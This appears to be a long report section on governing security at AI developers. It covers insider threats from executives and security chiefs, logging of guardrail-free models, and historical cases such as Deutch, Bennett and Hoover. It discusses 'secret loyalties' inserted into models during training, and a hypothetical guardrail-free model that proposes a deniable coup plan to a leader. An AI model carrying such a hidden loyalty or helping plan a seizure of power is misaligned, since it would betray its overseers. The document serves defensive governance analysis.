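Logs that staff review only afterwards help mainly against someone who needs many harmful answers from a model, because reviewers then have time to notice a pattern. An executive plotting against the board for months would probably need many answers, but one who wanted to know about a single flaw in a rival's systems might finish before anyone read the log.

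To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of a model's development, even after AI systems can do all the work. It also recommends that several people review all the code used to develop a model, because a sophisticated secret loyalty may need very specific code that a reviewer could spot.

The company would keep the digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so an executive who could alter one copy still could not hide a change to the weights. But a fingerprint only shows whether the model has changed since the company took the fingerprint. If somebody inserts a secret loyalty during training, the corrupted model will match its fingerprint. The fingerprint is therefore of little use unless the code review and the separation of duties have already worked.

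Forethought also wants a red team (a group that attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses) to try to reach a guardrail-free model and insert a secret loyalty. A realistic exercise would include someone posing as the chief executive and calling the desk with an urgent, plausible request, because playing only hackers would not test how staff respond to their own boss.

### Could a determined leader remove the safeguards?

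Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It gives several reasons for adopting them anyway, some better than others.

Some safeguards are outside a leader's control. A government cannot rewrite the terms of service for the AI it buys, and a company cannot abolish government oversight. Other powerful people might also resist the removal of a safeguard if they would lose information or influence. Contracts and laws can limit a leader in this way, but a logging service belongs to the company, and the chief executive can order staff to take it down.

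Forethought also thinks that safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden and the company has explained them well. A chief executive can hardly claim that a control is holding up research if it adds ten seconds to a login, but could easily, and perhaps fairly, make that complaint if it added a day.

The best reason for rules that no executive can waive is that many people who would abuse power might take it only if an easy opportunity came up. In one of Forethought's examples, a leader considers a coup only after a superintelligent model without guardrails points out that seizing power would best achieve the leader's aims, and drafts a plan that allows plausible deniability. If the leader cannot use such a model freely, this never happens. Nobody knows how common such leaders are, but the rules can be worth having even if they would not stop someone determined to get around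 them, just as door locks are worth having even though most would not stop a determined burglar.

Forethought adds that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to limits now, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. This may persuade the heads of rival companies while those companies are nearly level, but it would be less convincing to one whose company had pulled far ahead.

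### How often executives ask for exceptions

In two surveys, roughly half to three-quarters of senior executives admitted asking to get round a security measure in the previous year. Ivanti surveyed 454 executives in nine countries in late 2022 and put the figure at 49 per cent. An earlier survey by MobileIron, which sold security software for phones, put it at 76 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *C-suite execs often pressure IT teams to make security exceptions for them*. MobileIron surveyed only 50 executives, in Britain and the United States, so its figure represents about 38 people. CyberTalk's *Are CXOs the weakest link in cyber security* discussed MobileIron's results in June 2020, and Ivanti bought MobileIron later that year, so the two surveys are less independent than they appear.

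Most of the requests seem to have been about convenience. Among the executives in MobileIron's survey who had asked for an exception, 47 per cent wanted to connect an unsupported device to the network, and 45 per cent wanted to skip multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Sixty-eight per cent of the executives also said that IT security compromised their privacy.

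Neither survey shows how many requests succeeded, and both sponsors sell products that companies might buy if the results alarmed them. Ivanti suggests that refusing executives is difficult because they approve the security team's budget and jobs, and because an exception "just this once" makes the next one harder to refuse. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure it.

The evidence that companies grant exceptions in general is better. Replica Cyber's *Trading Safety for Speed* (2026) surveyed 200 American security leaders, all of whom said their organisation had granted security or compliance exceptions in the past year. About a third relied on informal approvals, such as an email, a chat message or a spoken agreement. Replica sells secure environments for risky work, and it did not ask whether the exceptions were for executives. Informal approvals are a particular problem when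 the requester is senior, because they leave little to review.

Executives also break rules without asking. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,001 British and American employees. It found that 65 per cent of senior decision-makers used AI tools that their employer had not approved, compared with 31 per cent of people below them. TrustedTech, which resells Microsoft products, claims that unapproved use rises almost perfectly with seniority, but its figure for entry-level staff is 36 per cent, higher than the average for everyone below the decision-makers.

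Of the decision-makers who gave reasons for using unapproved tools, 23 per cent mentioned concern about monitoring by their manager. Thirty-seven per cent of decision-makers said they would carry on despite a ban and disciplinary action, compared with 19 per cent of people below them. Using a forbidden writing tool is much less serious than using a frontier model without guardrails, but some of these people, like the caller on Saturday night, want to work without leaving a record.

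TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 81 per cent of office workers surveyed by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, believed that their leaders followed different standards on AI. The 2026 survey covered 1,250 people at large companies in four countries. It measured workers' beliefs, which may have been wrong.

Judging by these surveys, executives probably ask for exceptions often. None covered AI developers specifically, and nobody seems to have counted how often security staff agree.

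### John Deutch's home computers

John Deutch, who ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996, broke a rule that plainly applied to him. He used unsecured computers to write and store top-secret files on subjects from covert operations to spy satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Justice Dept. Reviewing Deutch Case for Illegalities* (2000). Some of these computers were at his home and connected to the internet, so a hacker might have been able to read the files.

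According to Inside Defense, Deutch told the CIA's inspector general that, as head of the agency, he had deliberately kept the files on unclassified computers so that other CIA officials could not reach them through the agency's network. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later found that he had also routinely used unapproved computers in two earlier senior posts at the Pentagon, including for a daily journal that contained classified information.

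A CIA computer security specialist found the files on 17 December 1996, as Deutch was leaving the agency. According to the Clinton Library, the CIA's personnel security office began to investigate in January 1997, but the inspector general did not open a formal investigation until March 1998, fifteen months after the discovery. The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department that same month. In April 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno declined to prosecute but suggested a review of whether Deutch should keep his security clearances.

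In August 1999, after 32 months, Deutch's successor, George Tenet, suspended the clearances indefinitely. The CIA (1999) announced that the inspector general had found no evidence that secrets had been lost, although the potential for damage had existed. A CIA spokesman knew of no precedent for such a suspension, according to CBS News' *CIA Pulls Deutch's Clearance*.

The inspector general concluded that some CIA officials' actions had delayed the Deutch inquiry, but that nobody had deliberately impeded it (Los Angeles Times, 2000). In May 2000 the CIA disciplined six current and former senior officials over their handling of the case. The heaviest punishment was a written reprimand. *CIA Reprimands 6 for Actions in Deutch Investigation* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the punishments insufficient. The CIA blamed the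 trouble mainly on a failure to follow its normal procedures for a serious security incident, according to a news report reposted by Information Security News. President Clinton pardoned Deutch in January 2001.

The CIA's security rules applied to Deutch, its director, without exemption, but they worked only if he chose to obey them. Staff discovered only as he was leaving office that he had put classified text on unapproved machines. A technical control that prevented this would have done more than a stricter rule. Ordinary deference then seems to have been enough to slow the investigation, even without a cover-up.

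The case offers some encouragement. A specialist examined the former director's computers, and somebody passed the findings on. The formal investigation came from the CIA's inspector general, whom the agency's director could not dismiss because only the president can.

### The security officers at USAID

Deutch bypassed his security staff without their knowledge. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of America's foreign aid, the security staff knew what was happening and refused to allow it.

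On 1 February 2025 a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk, came to USAID's headquarters and asked to see classified material in restricted areas. The Associated Press reported the next day, citing a current and a former official, that members of the team lacked high enough clearances. John Voorhees, the agency's director of security, and his deputy, Brian McGill, refused to let them in. The administration placed both men on leave, and the team got access the same day.

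Katie Miller, a member of Musk's operation, replied that nobody had seen classified material without the proper clearances. The two accounts cannot both be entirely right, and the two officers may have enforced the rule correctly or may have been mistaken about who had a clearance. That question matters more for judging the officers than for judging the rule, because in either case their refusal lasted only until someone senior enough removed them.

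At Twitter, a federal order had helped employees keep Musk's guests out of the company's systems. The USAID officers could also cite a legal duty, but the officials who might have enforced it worked for the same president as the team seeking access. The president has the final say over who may see classified information, so he could have granted the team clearances through the normal process. Removing two officers was another way to give the team access.

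The rule at USAID depended on people to enforce it, and the administration could replace those people. Building the rule into a system makes it harder to override, though somebody still has to run the system.

### An emergency procedure that also binds the chief executive

A rule with no exceptions would be dangerous in a crisis. For example, somebody may need administrator rights immediately to repair an access system that fails during a break-in. If the company has no official way to grant those rights, staff will probably find an unofficial one. A workable procedure allows the exception but does not let anyone, including the chief executive, skip the steps in the table.

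| Step | What happens | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The requester writes down what they need, why, and why it cannot wait | Reviewers have no stated reason to check later |
| Second approver | Someone outside the requester's chain of command agrees or refuses | A subordinate agrees out of fear |
| Time limit | The access ends by itself, perhaps after an hour | A single exception becomes permanent |
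| Record | The system copies every action to storage that the requester cannot alter | The requester deletes the evidence |
| Notice to the board | The system alerts a board committee as soon as the access begins | Directors hear about it months later, or never |
| Later review | Within a week, someone who took no part compares the record with the stated reason | The record exists, but nobody reads it |

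The procedure can override access restrictions, but not the requirement to keep a record. Repairing a broken system may require unusual permissions, but it never requires keeping the repair secret. If the recording system has failed, a second person can watch the session and write down what happens.

Only requests to grant or expand access need the second approver. Security staff can cut a connection or suspend an account on their own authority, but the later review must cover those decisions too.

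How an approver is chosen also affects the risk of improper approval. Suppose ten people can approve an emergency request, and each would approve an improper one 10 per cent of the time. A requester who can ask them one after another has about a 65 per cent chance of getting approval. If the requester must ask whoever is on the rota, the chance is 10 per cent. Requiring approval from two people on the rota cuts it to 1 per cent, as long as they decide independently.

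Two approvers will not decide independently if the same person can dismiss them both. If one gives in out of fear for their job, the other probably will too, so the second approval adds very little. For most employees' requests, a company can solve this by choosing an approver from another department. But every department answers to the chief executive, so the same procedure would restrain a junior engineer but not the chief executive.

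The same weakness affects the other steps. A chief executive who can dismiss the record's administrators can look for one who will edit it, and a reviewer who wants a promotion may accept a weak explanation.

At least one approver therefore has to be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an employee of the board committee or of an outside body. If a founder controls the board, that approver has to come from the outside body. A copy of the record should go to storage the chief executive's administrators cannot reach.

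This weakens the claim that reporting lines matter less than rules, since the rule cannot bind the chief executive unless somebody has an independent reporting line. But that person only has to handle rare exceptions, so management can keep control of the security department and its daily work, and the company avoids much of the confusion of giving its head of security two bosses.

### No switch at the desk

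On Saturday night, the officer on duty tells the chief executive that the desk cannot turn off the recording, but that the session can begin at once with the log on. The emergency procedure will not help, because it always keeps a record, and a briefing on Monday would hardly count as an emergency.

The chief executive gains nothing by firing the officer, since a replacement couldn't turn off the recording either. That puts the officer in a much easier position than Voorhees and McGill were in. The officer doesn't have to accuse the chief executive of anything, or even judge the executive's reasons.

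The company could encrypt the log and split the key between its outside lawyers and the board committee, so that neither could read it alone. This would protect the chief executive from gossip and curious administrators, but not from a court order in the lawsuit.

If the company had followed Forethought's advice not to keep a model without guardrails, there would be no such model to use that night. Engineers could fine-tune one for Monday's briefing, run the tests the agency wanted to know about, and delete it afterwards. The chief executive would see the results first-hand, but with other people present.

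A chief executive who still wanted privacy could order engineers to rebuild the service so that recording can be turned off. That would probably take days or weeks, giving the board committee time to object if anyone told it about the work. A quicker way would be to ask one loyal engineer who fine-tunes models every day for a private copy without guardrails. The security desk would never find out about the copy unless the company also logs and tests its fine-tuning runs.

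## The case against an independent security service

A company that logs and tests every fine-tuning run can find a secret copy of its model, but its security staff will also learn what every researcher is working on. Most ways of restraining a chief executive similarly give power to the people who enforce them. Someone has to run the recording service, judge exceptions and investigate people who evade the rules, and each of these powers makes that person harder to restrain.

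Critics of an independent security service worry that a team strong enough to refuse the chief executive could pursue its own ends. Its staff can read colleagues' messages, so they may learn who is having an affair or which director has been talking to a rival. They see the company's network traffic and might notice early that someone was planning to cut their budget. They also control access and can lock out an opponent. A head of security might use these powers to stay in the job while sincerely believing that the company would be unsafe under anyone else.

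### The guardianship dilemma

A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose them, but a weak guard leaves the ruler exposed to other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the simple version overlooks how a serious outside threat can make a coup less attractive, because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

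The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first, deciding whether to hire a general and, if so, the general's social group, competence, and resources. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, an outside threat arrives, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it.

The ruler gets 1 for keeping power and 0 for losing it, minus the cost of the army. The general gets 1 for ending up as ruler, 0 for losing, and a smaller reward, b, for serving a ruler who survives. This reward is higher for generals from privileged groups. Attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by c.

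In every fight, a side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. The general's strength, s, is competence multiplied by resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of T. The general's expected payoffs are therefore:

- Loyalty: b × s/(s + T)
- Coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

A general who rebels has to defeat the ruler as well as the threat the general was meant to fight. As that threat grows, the general becomes less likely to survive to enjoy the reward for either loyalty or rebellion, but what a general loses by attempting a coup stays the same. Once the threat is large enough, the general does better by staying loyal.

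The table is illustrative. Its values for b (0.25) and c (0.30) come from McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, but the strengths of the general and the threat are invented.

| General's strength | Outside threat | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | General's choice | General's chance against the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.08 | −0.03 | Loyalty | 33% |
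| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.05 | −0.17 | Loyalty | 20% |

The stronger general rebels against the ruler when the threat is small and stays loyal once the threat exceeds about 3.3. A ruler who knows that the threat is small can cut the general's strength to 2 by providing fewer resources, and accept a somewhat worse chance of defeating the threat. McMahon and Slantchev prove that, under their assumptions, a ruler who knows the size of the threat never faces a coup, though the army may be too weak for its job.

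The ruler faces the dilemma again when only the general knows how large the threat is. In the illustration, a ruler who provides a strength of 4 to meet a threat of 8 will face a coup if the threat turns out to be 1. Providing a strength of only 2 guards against that, but leaves a one-in-five chance of defeating the threat if it is 8.

The directors of an AI company are in a similar position, since they learn how many spies are after the model weights largely from their security staff. A head of security who exaggerates the danger may get a larger budget and wider powers. In the model, the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's. This is another reason to give directors a source of information outside the security department.

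The model also implies that the ruler does best by hiring the most competent general available and controlling the resources, which is a reason not to hire a weak head of security in the hope of getting an obedient one. As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 men besides Saddam Hussein in Iraq's high command at the end of its war with Iran, and found that he had kept or promoted 19 of them. They call this only suggestive, and Iraq's high command was very different from a software company.

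A guard can also betray a ruler without attacking. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers may decline to defend the ruler against an uprising. A security team could likewise let a rival faction take over a company by being slow to lock the faction's members out.

McMahon and Slantchev's model is a game played only once, so it cannot show a guard gaining power over many years, as happened at the Ford Motor Company.

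### Harry Bennett at Ford

Henry Ford sent Harry Bennett, a former sailor and boxer, to the company's huge River Rouge factory to be his "eyes and ears". Ford warned that others there might want to dismiss Bennett, but told him, "I'm the only one who can fire you." American Heritage's *Power Is The Prize*, an extract from a history of the company by Allan Nevins and Frank Ernest Hill, describes what Bennett did with this protection over nearly thirty years.

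Bennett ran the Service Department, which guarded the factory. Some of its work was legitimate, such as preventing fires and fraud. It also protected Ford's grandchildren, whom extortionists had threatened to blind. According to the Henry Ford museum's short biography, *Harry Bennett (1892-1979)*, the department grew to about 3,000 employees, and Bennett also managed the factory's employment office.

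Bennett's undercover men spied on the guards, who watched the workers and, increasingly, the executives. Bennett kept no records, wrote no reports and answered only to Ford. His men took a rule about "irregular intruders" as permission to throw out union organisers.

Bennett became more powerful as Ford's health failed. Ford had a stroke in 1938 and another in the early 1940s. His son Edsel was the company's president, but Ford trusted Bennett more. In April 1943 the head of purchasing, A. M. Wibel, refused to give a lucrative order to a supplier Bennett favoured. Edsel told Bennett to stop interfering, but Henry Ford took Bennett's side and Wibel lost his job.

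Edsel died that May. Bennett then had a lawyer draft an addition to Ford's will that would place the company under a board of trustees for ten years after Ford's death. By his own account, Bennett was to be the board's secretary. The family knew nothing about it. The lawyer never discussed it with Ford and relied on Bennett to tell him what Ford wanted.

Bennett also claimed to speak for Ford on daily business. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, recalled that when an important question came up, Bennett would drive off for a few hours and return with Ford's supposed decision. Henry II checked and found that Bennett had not seen Ford on those occasions.

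Charles Sorensen, the production chief and Bennett's main rival, left in March 1944. Henry Ford II nearly resigned when he later learned of the codicil. His aide John Bugas confronted Bennett, who burned the document on his office floor and handed Bugas the ashes in an envelope. The lawyer came to believe that the elder Ford had never signed it.

Bennett lost power only after Ford's family intervened. Ford's wife, Clara, and Edsel's widow, Eleanor, controlled large blocks of voting shares and wanted Henry Ford II to take over. Eleanor threatened to sell hers if the elder Ford refused. On 21 September 1945 the board made Henry Ford II president, and he stripped Bennett of his power the same day. Time's *The Little Giant Goes* reported that he then demoted or fired nearly a dozen of Bennett's men in two days and said that everyone would now be responsible "directly to me".

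Some of the story comes from the memoirs of Bennett and Sorensen, which often contradict each other. American Heritage warns against blaming Bennett for everything, because he could not have continued without Ford's approval.

Bennett is therefore an awkward example for opponents of an independent head of security. He answered only to the chief executive, and he became a contender for control when the chief executive could no longer supervise him. A board committee that appointed him, read his reports and met him in private might have noticed the danger sooner. His career does show how much power a security chief can gain by controlling what other people believe the chief executive wants.

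### J. Edgar Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI from 10 May 1924 until his death on 2 May 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017*. He formally reported to the attorney general, but his files gave him considerable independence.

A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies after Hoover's death and reported in April 1976. It concluded in *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* that the FBI's ability to gather information without effective restraint "gave it enormous power". FBI headquarters held more than 480,000 files on investigations of "subversion" alone, according to the committee's *Intelligence Activities*.

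Hoover could benefit from these files without threatening anybody. Politicians believed, correctly, that the FBI had damaging information about politicians and critics, and Hale Boggs, a leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, spoke of a "fear" of the Bureau. Hoover also used information to do favours, as when he warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy that a group planned to publish allegations about the president's personal life. The FBI volunteered such material to administrations of both parties, which strengthened its position with each.

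Presidents also asked for information. One night in 1968, President Johnson's staff wanted to know whom the Republican candidates had telephoned during a campaign stop. Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, refused to contact the telephone company so late. By DeLoach's account, Johnson then came on the line, reminded him who was Commander in Chief and demanded the information immediately. Hoover told DeLoach to "stand your ground", but ordered the check the next day.

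The previous year, a White House aide had asked DeLoach for information about several officials, including any links to Robert Kennedy, and said the president wanted no record of the request. DeLoach thought White House requests should be on record, so he wrote a memo about it anyway, which the senators could read nine years later.

The FBI could resist a president for a night, or insist on keeping a record, but it usually supplied what the president wanted. These favours helped protect its independence from everyone else. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, told the senators that the attorney general took the public criticism, while Hoover's popularity protected Hoover from the attorney general.

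Good internal procedures did not prevent the FBI's abuses. The Church Committee found that supervisors watched agents closely, that staff put nearly everything in writing, and that most of the activities it reviewed had proper approval within the agencies. A security department at an AI company could likewise follow an emergency procedure exactly and still abuse it, if the people who approve requests and review the records all work for the same head of security.

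Officials outside the FBI often failed to ask questions. In 1972 the attorney general said he did not know whether the FBI had written standards for domestic intelligence investigations.

Congress responded to Hoover's long rule by limiting later directors. In 1968 it required Senate confirmation of future directors, and a law of 15 October 1976, which *The Position of FBI Director* reproduces, set a single term of ten years. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1974) had said that an earlier version of the term limit was meant both to protect the director from improper pressure by superiors and to prevent a director from becoming "too independent and unresponsive".

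### Could it happen at an AI developer?

A company's security staff have no army, so if they lock the chief executive out of the building, the chief executive can call the police, sue them and hire replacements, and a court can decide who runs the company. Their colleagues can also leave for another employer, which is harder for people when a national police force keeps files on them.

Employees of a successful AI developer may also have good reasons to stay loyal, since they often own shares and could go to prison for stealing model weights. In the illustration, raising the general's reward for loyalty from 0.25 to 0.6 makes even the stronger general loyal when the threat is 1, because loyalty is then worth 0.48 to him and a coup is still worth 0.34. The example does not measure anybody's loyalty, but it shows why generous pay and a serious risk of punishment might matter more than keeping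 the security team small.

However, a security team at an AI developer might control access to the most capable models. Forethought warns that such models could let a few people do work that once required the cooperation of many. Bennett had some 3,000 employees to help him watch a factory, but a head of security whose models could read every message might need only a handful to watch a whole company. OpenAI is already using its models to search an enormous quantity of data for past incidents. This use is legitimate, but someone could use the same capability to watch employees.

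Administrator rights would make this worse, because a head of security who could reach a model without guardrails, turn off its log and approve changes to its code would have most of the access that Forethought worries about executives having.

Gomez and colleagues raise a narrower version of this worry, warning that auditors with access to model weights add to the risk of theft. McMahon and Slantchev wrote about armies, and the Church Committee wrote about government agencies, so applying their conclusions to an AI developer is an extrapolation.

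A head of security at an AI company seems much more likely to become hard to dismiss, as J. Edgar Hoover did, than to attempt a coup. Suppose a board committee can dismiss the head of security, but the security staff can read the committee members' email. A member with something embarrassing to hide might hesitate to call for a dismissal, even if nobody had threatened them.

### Fixed terms

A fixed term prevents a head of security from staying for decades, and a ban on reappointment removes the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, defended the FBI director's term limit, arguing that the longer one person runs such an agency, the harder it is for overseers to keep control.

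The FBI director's ten-year term stops a director from staying indefinitely unless Congress changes the law, but it does not protect the director from dismissal by the president. Congress let Robert Mueller stay two extra years in 2011, and President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

A ten-year term for the head of security would be far too long at a company whose technology changes every few months. Even with a five-year term, the company would eventually have to replace a good head of security, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. The departing officer would also take detailed knowledge of the company's weaknesses to the next employer, which might be a rival.

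### Splitting the department's powers

Bennett controlled guards, informers and hiring at the Rouge, so an employee who offended him had few places to turn. A company can divide such powers. One team could grant access to systems, another could investigate employees, and a third group outside the security department could hold the logs. An investigator who wanted to read someone's messages would have to justify the request to the group holding the logs, and could not also suspend the person's account.

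An independent security service makes coordination slower and poorer. More divisions could mean more warnings get lost between teams, as one did at OpenAI between May and July. McMahon and Slantchev similarly argue that measures that stop army commanders from coordinating a coup may also stop them from coordinating a defence.

A reasonable compromise would let the security department act as one team for a limited time during a break-in. Its emergency powers would then expire unless someone outside the department renewed them. A head of security who wanted to keep these powers would have a reason to find that the emergency was not over, so whoever decides on renewal would need independent information.

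### Inspecting the security team

Outside inspectors can check whether security staff follow the rules, provided that the staff do not control what the inspectors see. Limited access was a recurring problem for those inspecting the FBI. When the Justice Department investigated COINTELPRO, the Bureau's secret programmes to disrupt political groups, its investigators agreed to work from summaries the Bureau had prepared. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told lawmakers it could not assure them that its findings were complete, because the attorney general had denied it proper access to the FBI's investigative files.

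Overseers may also be too close to the people they inspect. In 1949 President Truman set up a committee to supervise domestic intelligence, but the FBI's director chaired it. The Church Committee thought this arrangement had apparently increased his power. Supervision later passed to a Justice Department division whose top two executives were former FBI officials, and the division provided little oversight. At an AI developer, the head of security should therefore have no say in choosing the inspectors, and recent members of the security department should not be inspectors.

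Inspecting a security service exposes its secrets to more people. As early as 1940, the FBI could resist the Justice Department's questions about its internal affairs by warning of leaks. A security department at an AI company will raise the same objection, often sincerely, and it will sometimes be right.

The secure rooms that Gomez and colleagues suggest for auditors would reduce this risk, but the security department should not choose which records to bring there. The inspectors could instead pick a random sample of cases from a list held outside the department, which would make it hard to hide a case unless it was never listed.

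### Limiting the files

Hoover's files were valuable partly because the FBI kept old allegations. When the White House asked for a "name check" on someone, staff searched the files without investigating whether what they found was true. A years-old rumour could therefore reach the president looking like the result of serious police work.

A company could forbid its security staff to collect information about employees' politics, health or love lives unless the information bore on a specific investigation. It could also delete the file on an employee whom investigators had cleared, say a year after the case closed. Someone outside the security department would have to approve any exception.

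Deleting records can also protect guilty people. An insider who steals secrets slowly may not look suspicious in any one year, so investigators need old records to see the pattern. If OpenAI had deleted the records of its old training and test runs, it might never have discovered the Medicare breach.

The company can reduce this conflict by treating records of its models differently from records about its people. It should keep logs of model and administrator activity for years, where the security department cannot alter them, and delete personal files much sooner. But the two kinds of record overlap, because a log of a researcher's work with a model also reveals a good deal about the researcher, so access to the older logs would need the same outside approval as access to someone's messages.

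Deleting an official file does not help if a security chief has a private copy. In 1975, FBI inspectors had to investigate what had happened to the files kept in Hoover's office. A company would have to keep investigation records in one system that logged every copy, and even that would not catch an officer who copied records by hand.

### The head of security calls the desk

In this version of the Saturday-night case, the caller is the head of security, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. The caller wants to use the guardrail-free model for two hours, with no log of the session.

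The caller has a better reason than the chief executive did. The head of security suspects that an engineer gave the model a secret loyalty on the chief executive's orders, and wants to test the model for it. One of the administrators may be passing logs to the chief executive, so an ordinary record of the session could warn the chief executive about the test.

The officer on duty works for the caller, who is the head of security. A rule that stops anyone outside the security function from turning off logging doesn't help, because the head of security is part of that function. The officer could ask the chief executive, but that would expose the investigation if the suspicion is right. If the suspicion is wrong, the head of security may be inventing an investigation to get private use of the model.

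The officer can offer a session whose log goes directly to the board committee's storage, encrypted so that neither the chief executive's administrators nor the security staff can read it. One of the committee's investigators would have to approve the session first. This would keep the test secret from the chief executive while recording what the head of security did, so a caller could no longer cite that secrecy as a reason for having no log.

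Waiting for the investigator to answer would probably do little harm, since a secret loyalty already in the model will still be there on Sunday. The matter would be more urgent if the chief executive were about to launch the model that night, but then the head of security should ask the committee to stop the launch, which does not require an unlogged session.

The investigator may call the committee's chair before deciding. The chair then has to judge a request from someone whose staff may have been able to read the directors' email for years. A chair who has written something indiscreet may be more inclined to approve the request, for fear that the email will be exposed.

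## Do insider-threat programmes count senior leaders among the threats?

The chair would want to know how often leaders betray their own organisations in order to judge the head of security's story. The wider dispute over who should control security depends partly on the same question, and also on whether organisations use security staff against their critics and whether security officers act differently when they report to someone else.

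Nobody seems to have counted cases of executives misusing frontier models, and there may not have been any. But practitioners who design insider-threat programmes have to decide whom to watch and who will read the findings, so their designs give some idea of how far they trust leaders.

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat. Martin and Mercer think insiders could do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile intelligence agency, recruits and directs them. They also warn that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". A framework may therefore leave out executives more out of habit than because of any finding that they are safe.

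### The rules for American agencies and contractors

In October 2011, the year after an army intelligence analyst leaked hundreds of thousands of classified documents, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* contains his order and the national policy that followed in 2012. The policy defines an insider as "Any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", which covers a cabinet secretary as well as a clerk.

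On paper, the policy does not treat leaders as trustworthy by default, except for the President and Vice President. They are the only people it excludes by rank, by leaving them out of its definition of an employee. An agency head with a clearance has to sign the same agreement as everyone else, accepting that the agency may monitor their activity on its networks and use the results against them.

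Agency heads have a great deal of control over the programmes. Each head approves the programme's policy, receives its annual report and appoints the senior official who runs it. The head also chooses the officials who review whether the programme follows the rules. An interagency task force can assess programmes from outside, but the order does not authorise it to examine an agency's systems "without advance consultation with the head of such agency".

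Suppose a programme's analysts discover that the agency's head keeps secret files on a home computer, as John Deutch did at the CIA. They can refer the matter to the inspector general or to law enforcement, including the FBI, over which most agency heads have no authority. But the standards contain no separate procedure for a case against the head, so the analysts' boss, whom the head appointed, would probably have to decide whether to refer it.

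The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which draws on work with more than 97 agencies, recommends that the official in charge have direct access to the agency's head. It reports that successful programmes have the head's "strong, personal, and visible support". Such access and support are useful because a programme needs records from many offices, and the head can order those offices to share them.

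The guide also advises agencies to choose reviewers from outside the programme, so that its managers cannot influence them. It does not recommend that reviewers also be independent of the agency's head, though it describes an arrangement that would help, in which two agencies review each other's programmes.

Defence contractors have a similar system under the Part 117 rules. The senior management official, usually the chief executive, appoints the head of the insider-threat programme. But the company must also send the government agency that oversees it any adverse information about employees with clearances. A report about the chief executive can therefore reach people outside the company, though a subordinate has to be brave enough to send it.

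Companies with no classified work can use general advice, such as the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. The guide defines the threat in terms of authorised access, past or present, with no exception for senior people.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should withstand. The study's lead author, Nevo, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the second level would not stop insiders, so a company that wants protection from its own staff has to aim for at least the third.

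Nevo's list of attack methods from the RAND study includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", which means getting a spy hired. An executive could be involved in any of these, but only as someone an outsider has recruited or threatened. The entry closest to a chief executive's own misconduct may be "organizationally approved access", but Nevo lists it among human intelligence methods.

Nevo also wants government teams to attack AI companies' systems using insiders' credentials, to test the defences against "rogue employees". He writes that key people who could undermine security by themselves "may require special protection". These people might be administrators or executives, and they might well need protection from kidnappers or blackmailers. But they could also misuse their power, which such protection would not prevent.

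Another of his proposals would restrict the chief executive as much as everyone else. He wants companies to harden every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, so that nobody can copy or alter a model alone. Fewer people would then need special protection.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into rules. It aims to stop operations by the most capable states, with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and budgets of up to $1 billion. The company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels based on the position's access to the most important models and systems, regardless of rank. People in more sensitive positions would undergo deeper vetting and closer monitoring, and would accept more restrictions on their lives, such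 as having to report their foreign contacts.

The draft's personnel rules do not mention executives, but they would severely restrict a chief executive. People could access the protected network only from physically secured areas called Red Zones. Only those at the fifth level, the highest, could enter one without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A chief executive could not use the model from home, and one below the fifth level would need a fifth-level escort at the office while the company logged what they did.

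The draft is weaker on who runs the insider-threat programme. It copies the text of PM-12, the insider-threat entry in a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards agency. In PM-12, the "department or agency head" designates a senior official to both implement and oversee the programme. In a company, the nearest equivalent of an agency head is the chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues add guidance on monitoring and on coordination between departments, but they do not have the board appoint the official.

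PM-12 also notes that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers", which makes personnel records especially useful. These records are less useful for a chief executive than for an engineer, because few employees will file a complaint about the person who runs the company, and the personnel department works for that person too. Even a programme that formally covers the chief executive is likely to have less information about them than about anyone else.

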